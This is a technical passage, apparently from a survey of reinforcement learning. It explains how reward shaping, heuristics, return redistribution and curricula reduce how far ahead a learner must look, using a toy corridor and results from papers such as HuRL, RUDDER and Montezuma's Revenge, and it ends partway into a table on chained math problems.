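Cheng and colleagues prove that the loss from training this way is the sum of a regret term and a bias term. The regret comes from solving the altered task imperfectly with limited experience, and it tends to be smaller when λ is small because short-horizon tasks need less data. The bias comes from solving the altered task instead of the real one, and it disappears at λ = 1, or at any λ if h equals V*. Choosing λ is like choosing between a simple statistical model, which is stable but may be wrong, and a flexible one that fits noise.

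If h is within ε of V* everywhere, their general upper bound on the bias is ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². This bound is loose. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0 it equals 100ε, whereas Sun and colleagues prove a bound of 18ε for the same one-step choice.

Cheng and colleagues prove a more useful bound by using the fact that overestimates and underestimates do different amounts of harm. They call a heuristic h improvable if, in every state, the agent can take some action whose immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is at least as high as the guess for the present state. The value function of any policy has this property. With an improvable heuristic, the bias is at most a discounted sum of how far h falls short of V* along the path of the best policy, and errors elsewhere don't affect this bound.

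The crude potential 0.1s is improvable. At λ = 0, it limits the bias from state 0 to 0.9 × (0.729 − 0.1) = 0.566, and the myopic learner that leaves by the door actually loses 0.556.

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives state 2 a guess of 2. That guess is not improvable, because no move from state 2 leads to anything worth that much. A one-step learner in state 3 goes back to state 2, finds no reward there, returns to state 3 and repeats the loop. A guess that is too low can make the learner settle for a smaller reward, but one that is too high can keep it where there is no reward at all. In classical planning methods such as A* search, by contrast, guesses should never underestimate the return.

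A good heuristic can also come from a poor policy. In a ten-state chain described by Cheng and colleagues, the values of a policy that moves at random make a better heuristic than those of a short-sighted policy, even though the random policy earns less from the starting state. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the values of a policy that moves at random are 0.135, 0.188, 0.284, 0.442 and 0.699 for states 0 to 4. These are all far below V*, but they rise towards the prize. A one-step learner that uses them as its heuristic compares 0.9 × 0.188 = 0.169 for going right from state 0 with 0.1 for the door, so it goes right, as it does in every other state.

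An agent that always walks left and out by the door has values of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which fall towards the prize. A one-step learner with this heuristic also walks left in states 0 to 3. Only the random agent's records contain information about the prize, because it sometimes gets there.

### Experiments with a shorter horizon

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, and ran 30 random seeds per comparison. In one sparse-reward task, a robot arm received −1 at every step until it reached a target. The heuristic was essentially minus 100 times the distance to the target, so the designer supplied the long-run information. Soft actor-critic struggled with this task both alone and with potential-based rewards from the same heuristic, but learned it with HuRL.

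For four other tasks, which had dense rewards, Cheng and colleagues built the heuristic by saving policies from various stages of a previous training run and fitting a network to the returns those policies had earned. HuRL learned faster with this heuristic, although the gain was minor in HalfCheetah, a running task, and HuRL may have settled on a worse solution in a swimming task. Shortening the horizon with a heuristic of zero gave no improvement, so the information in the heuristic mattered.

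The shorter horizon also mattered. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward, the best schedule kept λ near 0.95, and performance dropped when λ went above 0.98. If the original discount factor were 0.99, a λ of 0.95 would cut the discount horizon from 100 steps to about 17. HuRL had some advantage in these comparisons because the researchers tuned the λ schedule separately for each task and heuristic, after tuning the basic algorithm.

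The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on shaping without a shorter horizon. Sun and colleagues found that it helped, even when their learner looked ahead over the full length of the task. Cheng and colleagues found that it made soft actor-critic perform worse than it did without shaping. They suggest that the shaping rewards changed the scale of the values, and such algorithms are very sensitive to that scale. The papers used different algorithms and different potentials, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which concerns only the best policy.

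### Learning a reward for a short-sighted learner

A learner can also construct the helpful reward from its own experience. People usually judge an agent by its total reward but train it on discounted reward, because training becomes unstable when the discount factor γ is too close to 1. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) train a second network to produce a surrogate reward, chosen so that an agent that maximises the surrogate's discounted sum will also do well on the undiscounted total of the real reward.

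They prove that such a reward exists for any discount factor, including 0. Their construction adds a share of the best policy's later value to each reward, much as HuRL does with λ, so building the reward requires already knowing that value. In general, the surrogate reward must also depend on how much time is left.

For any γ above 0, a surrogate reward exists that orders all possible episodes correctly, because the designer can divide each reward by the discount that will apply to it. With γ = 0.1, the corridor's prize, which arrives with the fifth move, would have to be 10,000. To find a surrogate reward in practice, Tessler and Mannor take pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and add up the real rewards in each. They then train the network so that the discounted sums of the surrogate reward put the two stretches in the same order as the real totals.

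At γ = 0 this is impossible, as their counterexample shows. From state A, an agent can go to B and then C for a total of 2, to B and then D for a total of −1, or to E for 1. The episode through E should rank between the other two. But a myopic learner scores an episode by its first reward, and the other two both start with the move to B, so they get the same score. A designer can still make the myopic learner behave well by giving 2 for B and 1 for E, and then more for C than for D. But the next reward can't express how good every complete course of action is, because the 2 for B matches the episode's total only if the learner goes on to choose C.

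In a small grid world, each step gave a reward of −1, except in a puddle, where it gave −0.5. The best route to the goal had a total reward of −6.5. With a discount factor (γ) below about 0.7, an agent trained on the real reward stayed in the puddle and got −11. The surrogate rewards for these low discount factors gave even a learner with γ = 0 enough information to reach the goal.

Tessler and Mannor also tried the method on Hopper, with episodes of 1,000 steps and five random seeds per setting. The scores are average totals of the real reward:

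| Discount factor | Discount horizon (steps) | Real reward | Surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |

The surrogate reward helped most at horizons of about 30 to 50 steps. At 10 or 20 steps it roughly doubled the score, but the robot still performed badly. It did not help at γ = 1, where the real reward alone gave only 1,474. The exact figures are uncertain because there were five seeds and the standard deviation was 730 at γ = 0.97.

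The long-run information came from the learner's own episodes, not from an expert or an earlier dataset. The second network compared these episodes over stretches of up to 100 steps. Training still had to account for distant outcomes, but it did so afterwards, using recorded behaviour, and the policy trained on the result had a much shorter discount horizon.

### Spreading a late reward over the steps that earned it

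*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) goes further and aims to make the expected future reward zero at every step, so that the learner only needs to average the immediate rewards for each action. It redistributes the return of a finished episode over the steps, so that each step's reward is the change it made to the expected return. The paper uses γ = 1.

If an agent in the corridor moves at random, without discounting, it reaches the prize from state 0 in one episode out of six and otherwise leaves by the door, so its expected return is 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.1 = 0.25. From states 1 to 4 the expected returns are 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. Each step to the right raises the expected return by 0.15 and each step to the left lowers it by the same amount, including steps through the two exits. If the agent receives this change as its reward for each step, plus the initial 0.25 with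 its first move, the rewards of every episode still add up to the original return. For example, five steps to the right give 0.25 + 5 × 0.15 = 1, and leaving by the door at once gives 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1.

A learner with γ = 0 now prefers moving right in every state. Nobody had to know where the prize was to produce these rewards, which have the same form as the 0.2 per step that the designer added in the first version of the shaped corridor, with a penalty of the same size for going back.

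The redistributed rewards depend on the policy that produced the episodes, so the method has to redistribute the return again as the policy changes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, an ideal redistribution leaves the advantages unchanged. A learner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward therefore improves on that policy, but it may not reach the best policy in a single round.

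In practice, the learner isn't given the expected returns, so RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict the final return at every step of an episode. The reward for each step is the change in the prediction. In a game of bowling, the score comes at the end of the episode, but the redistributed reward appears when the player steers the ball towards the pins, because that is when the prediction changes. A correction at the end of the episode makes up for any prediction error, so the total always equals the real return and the best policies stay the same. Poor predictions can still slow learning and may produce misleading rewards during the episode.

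In the corridor, potential-based shaping can nearly match redistribution, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that it can't achieve an ideal redistribution because it keeps the original reward where it is. If the designer uses the random agent's expected returns as the potential, every step earns exactly what it does under redistribution, apart from the initial 0.25. The last step, for example, earns 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The practical difference is that RUDDER includes a way to learn these numbers and keep them up to date.

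The RUDDER paper includes a test designed to be hard for shaping. An agent in a grid makes 20 moves, but only the first two affect its reward. The right pair gives a reward of −50 at once and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 at once and nothing later. RUDDER learned the right pair much faster than potential-based shaping did, and the gap appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. The paper also compares RUDDER with a standard algorithm on 52 Atari video games, with three random seeds per game. RUDDER learned faster on 32 of them and had the higher final score on 29, against 23 for the standard algorithm. The overall lead was modest, and the clearest gains were in games with long delays, such as *Bowling*.

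Later methods divide the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a successor to *RUDDER* that gives every step of an episode an equal share. In the corridor, each step of the direct walk to the prize would then earn 0.2, and leaving at once by the door would earn 0.1.

All these methods need some episodes that go well. The random agent in the corridor finds the prize one time in six, but in a much longer corridor it might never find it, and then there would be no late reward to redistribute. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest recordings of human experts as one remedy, so people again supply part of the long-run information.

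Information from the learner's own episodes can also change as those episodes change. Suppose the prize disappears while the agent is still moving at random. After training on enough new episodes, the network predicts a return of 0.083 in state 0 and less in every state further right. A step to the right now earns about −0.017 and a step to the left about 0.017, so even a learner with γ = 0 turns back towards the door.

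## Experiments that vary how far ahead a learner must look

In the corridor, a better potential reduced the number of steps a learner had to look ahead. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) formally defined this number as the reward horizon and tested whether learning slows as it grows.

### The reward horizon and the critical region

A task has a reward horizon of H if a learner that considers only the next H steps still picks the best first action in every state the best policy visits. Laud and DeJong also require the average returns of the best plan and competing plans to differ enough, relative to their random variation, that the learner can tell them apart in a reasonable number of trials. The states the best policy visits form the critical region. In a deterministic environment, this region contains only about one state per step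 of the task, however many other states exist.

Their algorithm, HORIZON_LEARN, works through the critical region from the start. In a state where it hasn't yet learned the best action, it tries every H-step plan, repeats each one often enough to average out chance, and adopts the first action of the best plan. From then on it always takes that action there, which brings it to the next unlearned state. It stops after a long enough run of episodes that pass only through learned states.

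With two actions, no randomness and a reward horizon of H, there are 2ᴴ plans to try in each state. The bare corridor has 32, and the designer's bonus of 0.2 per step reduces this to 2 by cutting the reward horizon to one. If the prize were 20 steps away, there would be about a million plans without the bonus and still only 2 with it. The learning time is therefore exponential in the reward horizon. It does not depend on the total number of states, because the algorithm never needs to go more than H steps off the path it has already settled.

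Random outcomes make the search harder because a plan must then specify an action for every state that might result. With two actions and two possible outcomes for each, there can be 128 plans of three steps. Laud and DeJong's formula gives 32, so their bound looks too low for a search that tries every plan. The algorithm also needs H as an input, so someone must already know how informative the rewards are.

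### A walker that gets its hints late

Laud and DeJong then turned to ordinary Q-learning, which makes no explicit use of the reward horizon. The task was to make a simulated two-legged walker cover as much distance as possible in a fixed time, about 30 actions. They used a shaping reward that had worked well in their earlier research and varied how often the learner received it. In one version it came after every action, and in others it came only every 5 or 15 actions, as the average of the shaping rewards over that interval. They averaged each result over ten runs.

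| When the shaping reward arrived | Episodes until the walker first averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The order is what the theory predicts, but learning time grew much more slowly than exponentially. An interval 15 times as long made learning take about three times as long. Lengthening the interval also reduced the total shaping reward. Because the learner received averages and not sums, an episode contained about 30 shaping rewards with the shorter interval and only 2 of similar size with the longer one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the smaller total.

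### Acting greedily on the results of random play

The reward horizon excludes everything after H steps, but a learner can easily get some information about the distant future. In the corridor, the values of an agent that moves at random were enough to guide a one-step learner to the prize. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan found that this works surprisingly often in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023).

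They built an algorithm around the idea, called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. At each point in the task, GORP tries every sequence of k actions. It follows each sequence with random play to the end of the episode, repeats this m times and averages the totals. It then adopts the first action of the best sequence and moves on one step. If there are A actions, each step of the task takes Aᵏ × m trials. The effective horizon expresses this cost as a single exponent:

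H = k + logₐ m (with the logarithm to base A)

k and m are chosen to make H as small as possible while GORP still has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. For example, with two actions, searching one step ahead with 8 random trials per action costs 16 trials. Searching four steps ahead with a single trial per sequence also costs 16, and both correspond to an effective horizon of 4.

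If only one sequence of T actions earns a reward of 1 and every other sequence earns nothing, random play almost never finds that sequence, and the effective horizon is about T. If every correct action earns 1 immediately, the effective horizon is small and barely depends on T. Delaying all those rewards until the end of the episode doesn't change the effective horizon, because a random trial earns the same total. The same delay would raise Laud and DeJong's reward horizon from 1 to T. A distant reward is hard for GORP to learn from when random play rarely earns any of it, but the delay itself doesn't make learning harder.

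To compare the measure with practice, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 environments without randomness. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. They listed every state of each environment, tens of millions in some cases, to calculate exact values. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps, and they shortened some to keep the tables manageable.

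In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest expected return if every later action were random. The researchers ran PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy network directly, for five million steps in each environment. It found the best policy in 80 of these 104 environments but in only 15 of the other 51.

The table shows how well several measures predicted the results of PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). The correlations compare the predicted and actual order of training times where the algorithm succeeded. The accuracy figures show how often each measure correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed.

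| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length and number of actions only | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |
| Results of the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 85% | 99% |

Like the reward horizon, the effective planning window leaves out rewards beyond a certain number of steps. The effective horizon did better on every figure, though only slightly at predicting DQN's successes. Always predicting success would have been right 61 per cent of the time for PPO and 75 per cent for DQN. The researchers chose each measure's cut-off after seeing the results. The predicted training times were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

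GORP memorises a fixed sequence of actions, which fails when the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced GORP's averages with a neural network that predicts the total reward of random play from any state and action. Their algorithm, SQIRL, then improves these predictions by looking a few steps ahead. They tested it on the same 155 environments, with a 25 per cent chance at each step that the agent would repeat its previous action. In more than half of them, an agent that always chose the action with the highest expected reward under random play still got at least 95 per cent of the best possible return.

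SQIRL solved 69 of these environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85 per cent of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The researchers tuned k and m separately for each environment, which favours SQIRL in the count. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding the other algorithms, and its tendency to succeed and fail in the same environments as PPO and DQN is better evidence for that than the number it solved.

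These results concern how much search and experience a task requires during training. They suggest that PPO often succeeds where the outcomes of random play contain most of the necessary information. They don't show whether the trained policy looks ahead when it picks an action, which would require testing the policy itself.

### Whether shaping changes the effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan also made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments and compared the predicted changes in training time with the actual ones. The correlation for the effective horizon was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the effective planning window. The effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Measures that ignore rewards, and so always predict no change, were typically off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9, so shaping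 evidently made little difference to PPO in many of these environments. The paper concludes that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, which overstates these results.

In theory, strict potential-based shaping cannot change the effective horizon. GORP adds up all rewards to the end of each trial, and this shaping shifts every total from a given state by the same amount, so GORP makes the same choices after the same number of trials. Any predicted change must come from something else, such as potentials left over at a time limit or the upper bounds used to estimate the effective horizon.

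So potential-based shaping cannot help a learner that compares complete outcomes from the same state, but it can help one that stops counting rewards early, as in the corridor. It may also help DQN, which uses its own estimates in place of later rewards.

### Rewards computed to need little lookahead

Designers can also choose the whole reward with lookahead in mind. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) start with a policy they want an agent to learn and search for rewards that teach it quickly. They define a reward's subjective discount as the lowest discount factor for which the target policy is best there and at every value up to the learner's own discount factor. The subjective discount is about 0.56 in the bare corridor and 0 with the designer's bonus of 0.2 per step and the matching penalty.

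They find such rewards with a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. The programme chooses rewards, each between −1 and 1, to maximise a margin δ. In every state, the target action must beat all others by at least δ, both at the learner's real discount factor and at a lower trial value. The learner still trains with the real discount factor, so these experiments test whether a reward that *could* work with less lookahead is also easier to learn from.

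In a small grid with a goal and a lava square, the researchers generated about 10 million random rewards, of which 5,000 produced the target policy. Those with low subjective discounts generally led to faster Q-learning, though the relationship was imperfect. Among the rewards from the linear programme, learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount. The researchers suggest an effect like regularisation, which keeps a learner from fitting noise. Requiring a very low subjective discount can also shrink the margin δ, which leaves less room for error in the learner's estimates.

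They then tried a row of 60 states with the goal at one end and a discount factor of 0.95:

| Reward | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| −1 per step, 1 at the goal | 0.924 |
| The same, but −0.7 at every third state | 0.951 |
| Computed rewards at every third state, rising towards the goal | 0.823 |
| A computed reward for every state | 0.213 |

The agent learned much faster with the rising rewards than with the constant −0.7, and it learned more slowly with the constant than with no intermediate rewards. Another dense reward, which the researchers chose for its tiny margin between actions, also performed badly. A dense reward is therefore not necessarily informative. Every intermediate value in the computed dense reward was negative, which kept the agent from preferring those rewards to the goal.

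The linear programme needs the complete target policy as input, so all the foresight is already in that policy. The learner only uses the rewards to recover a policy that the designer had to know to compute them.

### Fewer places to explore

A designer's estimate can also save time by showing which states a learner doesn't need to visit. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) added such estimates to UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by giving a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. UCBVI is efficient in the worst case, but it may have to visit every state because any of them might contain a large reward.

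The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ and a factor β such that V* never exceeds βṼ. The altered algorithm shrinks the exploration bonus where Ṽ is small and caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ. It stops taking an action once the highest value that action could still have is below the value of another action. It also stops visiting states that it can reach only through such actions.

Suppose the corridor's door led to a wing with a thousand rooms, and the designer's estimate implied that going through the door was worth at most 0.3. Walking to the prize is worth 0.656 from state 0, so the learner would abandon the door after a limited number of visits and leave most of the wing unexplored. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward lost during learning. The bound's leading term counts only the states that remain after this pruning.

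In simulated mazes, the altered algorithm learned faster than ordinary UCBVI, and capping the values usually helped more than scaling the bonuses. The gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a maze and the estimate ruled out one half, but small in a single winding corridor, where there was little to rule out. The estimates were copies of the true V* distorted by random factors, so making them required solving the maze first. The experiments therefore show how much an estimate of a given quality can speed up learning, but they leave out the work needed to obtain one.

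### Planners that cannot see far enough

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, drops the requirement, assumed so far, that the agent end up with the best policy for the original reward. It separates the designer's measure of success, called fitness, from the reward the agent receives. The optimal-reward problem is to find the reward that leads a particular agent to the highest expected fitness over its lifetime, across a range of environments. The best reward may differ from fitness if the agent has a short life, a poor model of the world or too little computing power.

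In one experiment, a Q-learning agent lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes. It could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at once, and there was no food during the first half of its life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and kept the one that led to the most food eaten. Under that function, a hungry agent lost 0.01 when a box was half open and 0.05 otherwise, so it learned to find and open boxes before they held any food. It ate more over its lifetime than an agent with the best reward based on eating alone.

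The information that opening boxes would pay off later came from the search over rewards, which tested each candidate reward over whole lifetimes, although someone who watched only the agent might think it was preparing for the future. Singh and colleagues add that shaping which preserves the best policy would be of limited use here, because its influence fades with learning and a bonus for opening boxes has to last until the food arrives.

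Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the same idea to planners and directly varied how far ahead the planners looked. A simulated bird lived in a three-by-three grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared in one of the other two. The bird always knew where the worm was, but it could plan only d steps ahead with a model it learned from experience. The designer's reward was 1 per worm. From the worst position, the bird had to look 8 steps ahead to find that reward. With a smaller d, all its plans could look equally worthless, in which case it moved at random.

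The researchers added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current state. The reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the combination of this reward and the worm reward that led the bird to eat the most worms. They then measured the results over 200,000 steps and averaged them over 200 trials.

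The altered reward made no difference at depth 0, where the planner looks at no rewards and acts at random, or at depths 8 and 9, where the designer's own reward already led to the best behaviour. At the depths in between, it helped a great deal. In some cases, a planner with the altered reward did at least as well as one that looked two steps further with the designer's reward.

This is the most direct evidence that a reward can substitute for lookahead, since the researchers set the planning depth rather than inferring it from behaviour. But the added reward doesn't indicate where the worm is. It makes the bird search the grid systematically until the worm is within range of its own planning. The knowledge that such searching helps came from the researchers' simulations.

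An altered reward can still help a learner that plans far ahead. In another experiment, the bird could plan without a depth limit but could see the worm only when they were in the same square. With the designer's reward, it ate about 2 worms in 200,000 steps, while random movement brought 1,200. The bird got stuck because its model led it to expect food where it had eaten before. With the added reward for actions not taken recently, it ate about 14,900 worms, compared with about 23,100 for a planner that kept track of where the worm might be.

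A planner with limited depth can also score the states where its search stops, as THOR did with its estimate of V*. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, showed that in many planners every such score has an equivalent reward. For example, a planner that scores those states with Φ makes the same choice as one that instead adds potential-based rewards built from Φ. Along each path, these rewards cancel except for a term at the start, which is the same for every path, and a term at the state where the search stops.

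The converse is false, because a reward can also depend on what happens along the way. This flexibility improved performance when a planner made other approximations besides its limited depth. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) later adapted the approach to Atari games, where the planner learned a bonus reward to make up for searches that were too shallow or too few.

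## Experiments with curricula that start near the goal or with short tasks

In the corridor, a curriculum that moves the starting state back from 4 to 0 can shorten a learner's search without changing the task's own reward. In the first stage, a Q-learner with γ = 0.9 soon learns a value of 1 for the step from state 4 to the prize. A step right from state 3 earns no reward but leads to a state with a learned value of 1, so its value becomes 0.9. The value of stepping right falls to 0.81 at state 2 and 0.656 at state 0, where the door is worth only 0.1. At each later stage, the value learned in the previous stage acts as a nearby reward.

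A learner with γ = 0 gains nothing from this order, because it ignores the value of the next state. With γ = 0.5, the learner would still leave by the door, because 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 is less than 0.1. A curriculum reduces the search needed, but the discount horizon must still be long enough for the task.

### A long search cut into short ones

Starting near the goal can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose a task consists of 40 choices between two actions, and only one sequence of 40 earns the reward. An agent that chooses at random needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts, or 10¹², to succeed once. If the designer starts the agent four choices from the end, it needs about 2⁴ = 16 attempts. Next it starts eight choices from the end, searches for the first four of those and carries out the four it already knows. Ten stages cover the whole task in about 10 × 16 = 160 attempts.

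This assumes that the agent carries out each learned stretch reliably. If it gets each learned choice right 99 per cent of the time, the total rises to about 190 attempts. At 90 per cent, the total is about 2,000, because in the last stage the agent has to get 36 learned choices right in a row, which it does about once in 44 attempts.

The designer also needs to put the agent into those intermediate states. That usually requires a simulator that can start from any state, and a known goal state or a recording of someone completing the task.

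### A robot that practised easy shots first

The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists "learning from easy missions" among the earliest methods of this type. Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996), in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated its benefit for a chain of k states with m possible actions in each. In the worst case, a Q-learner that starts at the far end needs mᵏ trials to reach the goal once. That success changes only the value of the state next to the goal, so the learner has to succeed again to update the state before it. If the learner starts next to the goal and its starting point moves back one state at a time, it needs at most m × k trials in total.

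Asada and colleagues' robot, a small radio-controlled vehicle with one camera, had to shoot a ball into a goal. It received a reward of 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.8. They expected a reward based on distance to make learning much faster, but thought it would be hard to keep the robot from settling on a poor behaviour that no small change improves.

They trained the robot in simulation. When they placed the robot and ball at random, a week of computing was not enough. They then sorted the starting positions into groups by how large the goal appeared in the camera image, and moved to the next group once the values had almost stopped changing. They moved on after about 1.5 million and 4.7 million time steps (a million steps correspond to nine hours of real time). Even a version that used only the easiest group learned much more than one without a curriculum.

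In nearly 100 tests on the real robot, the learned policy scored about 60 per cent of the time. In a separate comparison, the learning method succeeded 78.5 per cent of the time and a hand-built controller 98.6 per cent. The controller used measurements of the camera and the robot that the learning method did not have. When designers know that much about a task, they may do better to write the policy themselves.

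### Generating the starting states automatically

Asada and colleagues had to know which positions were easy, but in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) the designer supplies only one state in which the task is complete. The method takes short random walks from that state and uses the states it reaches as starting points. It keeps those from which the policy succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time and takes new random walks from them, so the starting points spread outwards from the goal.

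This approach requires a simulator that can start from any state. It also requires that random actions can lead from the goal to every starting state and back. Many assembly tasks meet this second requirement, but a task that involves breaking something would not.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to put a ring on a tight-fitting peg. In another, it had to insert a key into a lock, turn it, push it forward and turn it back. Policies trained from starting states spread evenly over the whole region succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with the ring and about 2 per cent with the key, and only from positions very close to the goal. Policies trained with the reverse curriculum succeeded from a wide range of distant positions. Both methods used the same learning algorithm and γ = 0.998, which gives a discount horizon of 500 steps, equal to the length of the longest episode in these two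 tasks.

Florensa and colleagues also tried combining their curriculum with a penalty for distance from the goal. The penalty made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened results on the key task. Far from the goal, distance is a poor guide to progress because the arm may have to move away before it can approach correctly.

### Backwards through a recorded game

A designer who has a recording of a success can take starting points from it instead of finding them by random walks. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, did this for an Atari game in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one game of about 15 minutes with a score of 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Training began near the end of the recording. They moved the starting point earlier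 whenever at least 20 per cent of the agent's attempts matched or beat the recorded game's score from that point on.

They first tested the idea on a cliff walk, where one of two actions leads forward and the other leads over the edge. The number of steps needed to learn the walk grew exponentially with its length when the agent started at the beginning, but only quadratically when it worked backwards from the end. Asada and colleagues' estimate is linear because they counted trials rather than steps, and a trial on a longer walk takes more steps.

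After two weeks of training on 128 GPUs, the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent could play from the start of the game and scored 74,500. The best earlier result in the comparison was 41,098. The agent collected diamonds that the demonstrators had missed and used a key that they hadn't known would reappear. The reward was still the game's own score, so the agent could earn more by departing from the recording.

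The agent did not depart far from the demonstration, though. When the game repeated the agent's previous action with a probability of 25 per cent at each frame, its average score fell to about 10,000. With 1 per cent random actions, it was 8,400. These disturbances also hurt human players, but less. A random delay of up to 30 moves at the start did little harm. The policy's own random choices kept it from reproducing the recorded states exactly, so it had to cope with similar ones and could not rely on a fixed list of moves. Still, it had practised mainly in states close to one route. The same method failed on *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*, where Salimans and Chen could not find settings that worked for the whole curriculum. Training was also too expensive for them to repeat the successful run and see how reliable it was.

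### Starting where another policy leaves off

Outside a simulator, researchers cannot instantly put a robot into an arbitrary state. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by having a second policy, the guide, take the robot there. The guide acts for the first part of each episode and the learner for the rest. As results improve, the guide hands over earlier, until the learner does the whole task. The guide can come from demonstrations, earlier training or a hand-written script.

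Uchendu and colleagues prove that, for learners that explore by simple random actions, this can reduce the experience needed from exponential in the task length to polynomial. The main condition is that the guide visits the states the best policy would visit, even if it doesn't choose the right actions in them.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift any object from a table, with a reward only for success. With 20 demonstrations, imitation alone succeeded 19 per cent of the time. QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning for robots, never succeeded when it had the demonstrations in its memory, but reached 91 per cent when a guide trained on them acted first in each episode. With 200 demonstrations, QT-Opt reached 92 per cent with or without the guide. On the harder task of lifting one particular object, the guide raised success from 15 to 52 per cent even with 2,000 demonstrations. These results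 are averages over three random seeds.

The order of the stages mattered more in some tasks than in others. When the handover came at a random point in each episode, the robot still lifted objects 89 per cent of the time with 20 demonstrations, though it learned more slowly at first. In a simulated maze, however, the ordered curriculum scored 86.7 and the random version 56.2, and Salimans and Chen found a gradual order essential. This may be because many random handovers on a short task leave the learner close enough to the goal to succeed, while on a 15-minute game nearly all of them would leave it too far away.

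### Language models that finish a given solution

For a language model, the state is the text so far, so a trainer can restart from any point in a written solution. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) show the model the first part of a correct solution and reward it for completing the rest. They adjust how much they reveal separately for each problem, showing less when the model does well and more when it does badly. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, a search for the whole solution succeeds with probability pⁿ. Their method replaces that search with n searches that each succeed with probability about p.

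They tested it on an artificial task where the model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair is free, and the second depends on the first, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. With 1,024 worked examples, a model with about a billion parameters learned the task in under 700 training iterations. Ordinary reinforcement learning, after training on the same examples, learned only the format. An earlier method that started from all points in the solutions equally often was still making mistakes after 16,000 iterations.

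The method also improved results on mathematics problems for models without instruction tuning. It did not help instruction-tuned models, or others whose earlier training had already covered most types of problem. Amani and colleagues suggest that these models had little uncertainty left for exploration to resolve.

### Chains of short problems

The designer can also begin with short tasks and make them longer. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, by using the answer to one problem as a number in the next. In one example, a babysitter's earnings of 10 dollars determine the price of a wallet, and the 5 dollars still needed to buy it become the number of pages in a letter. The final question is how many pages the letter's writer produces in a year. The model is rewarded only if it gets this last answer, 1,040,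 right.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each stage. The table compares the percentage of chains it solved with the results of other ways of using the same amount of compute. Training included no chains of length 6 to 8.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
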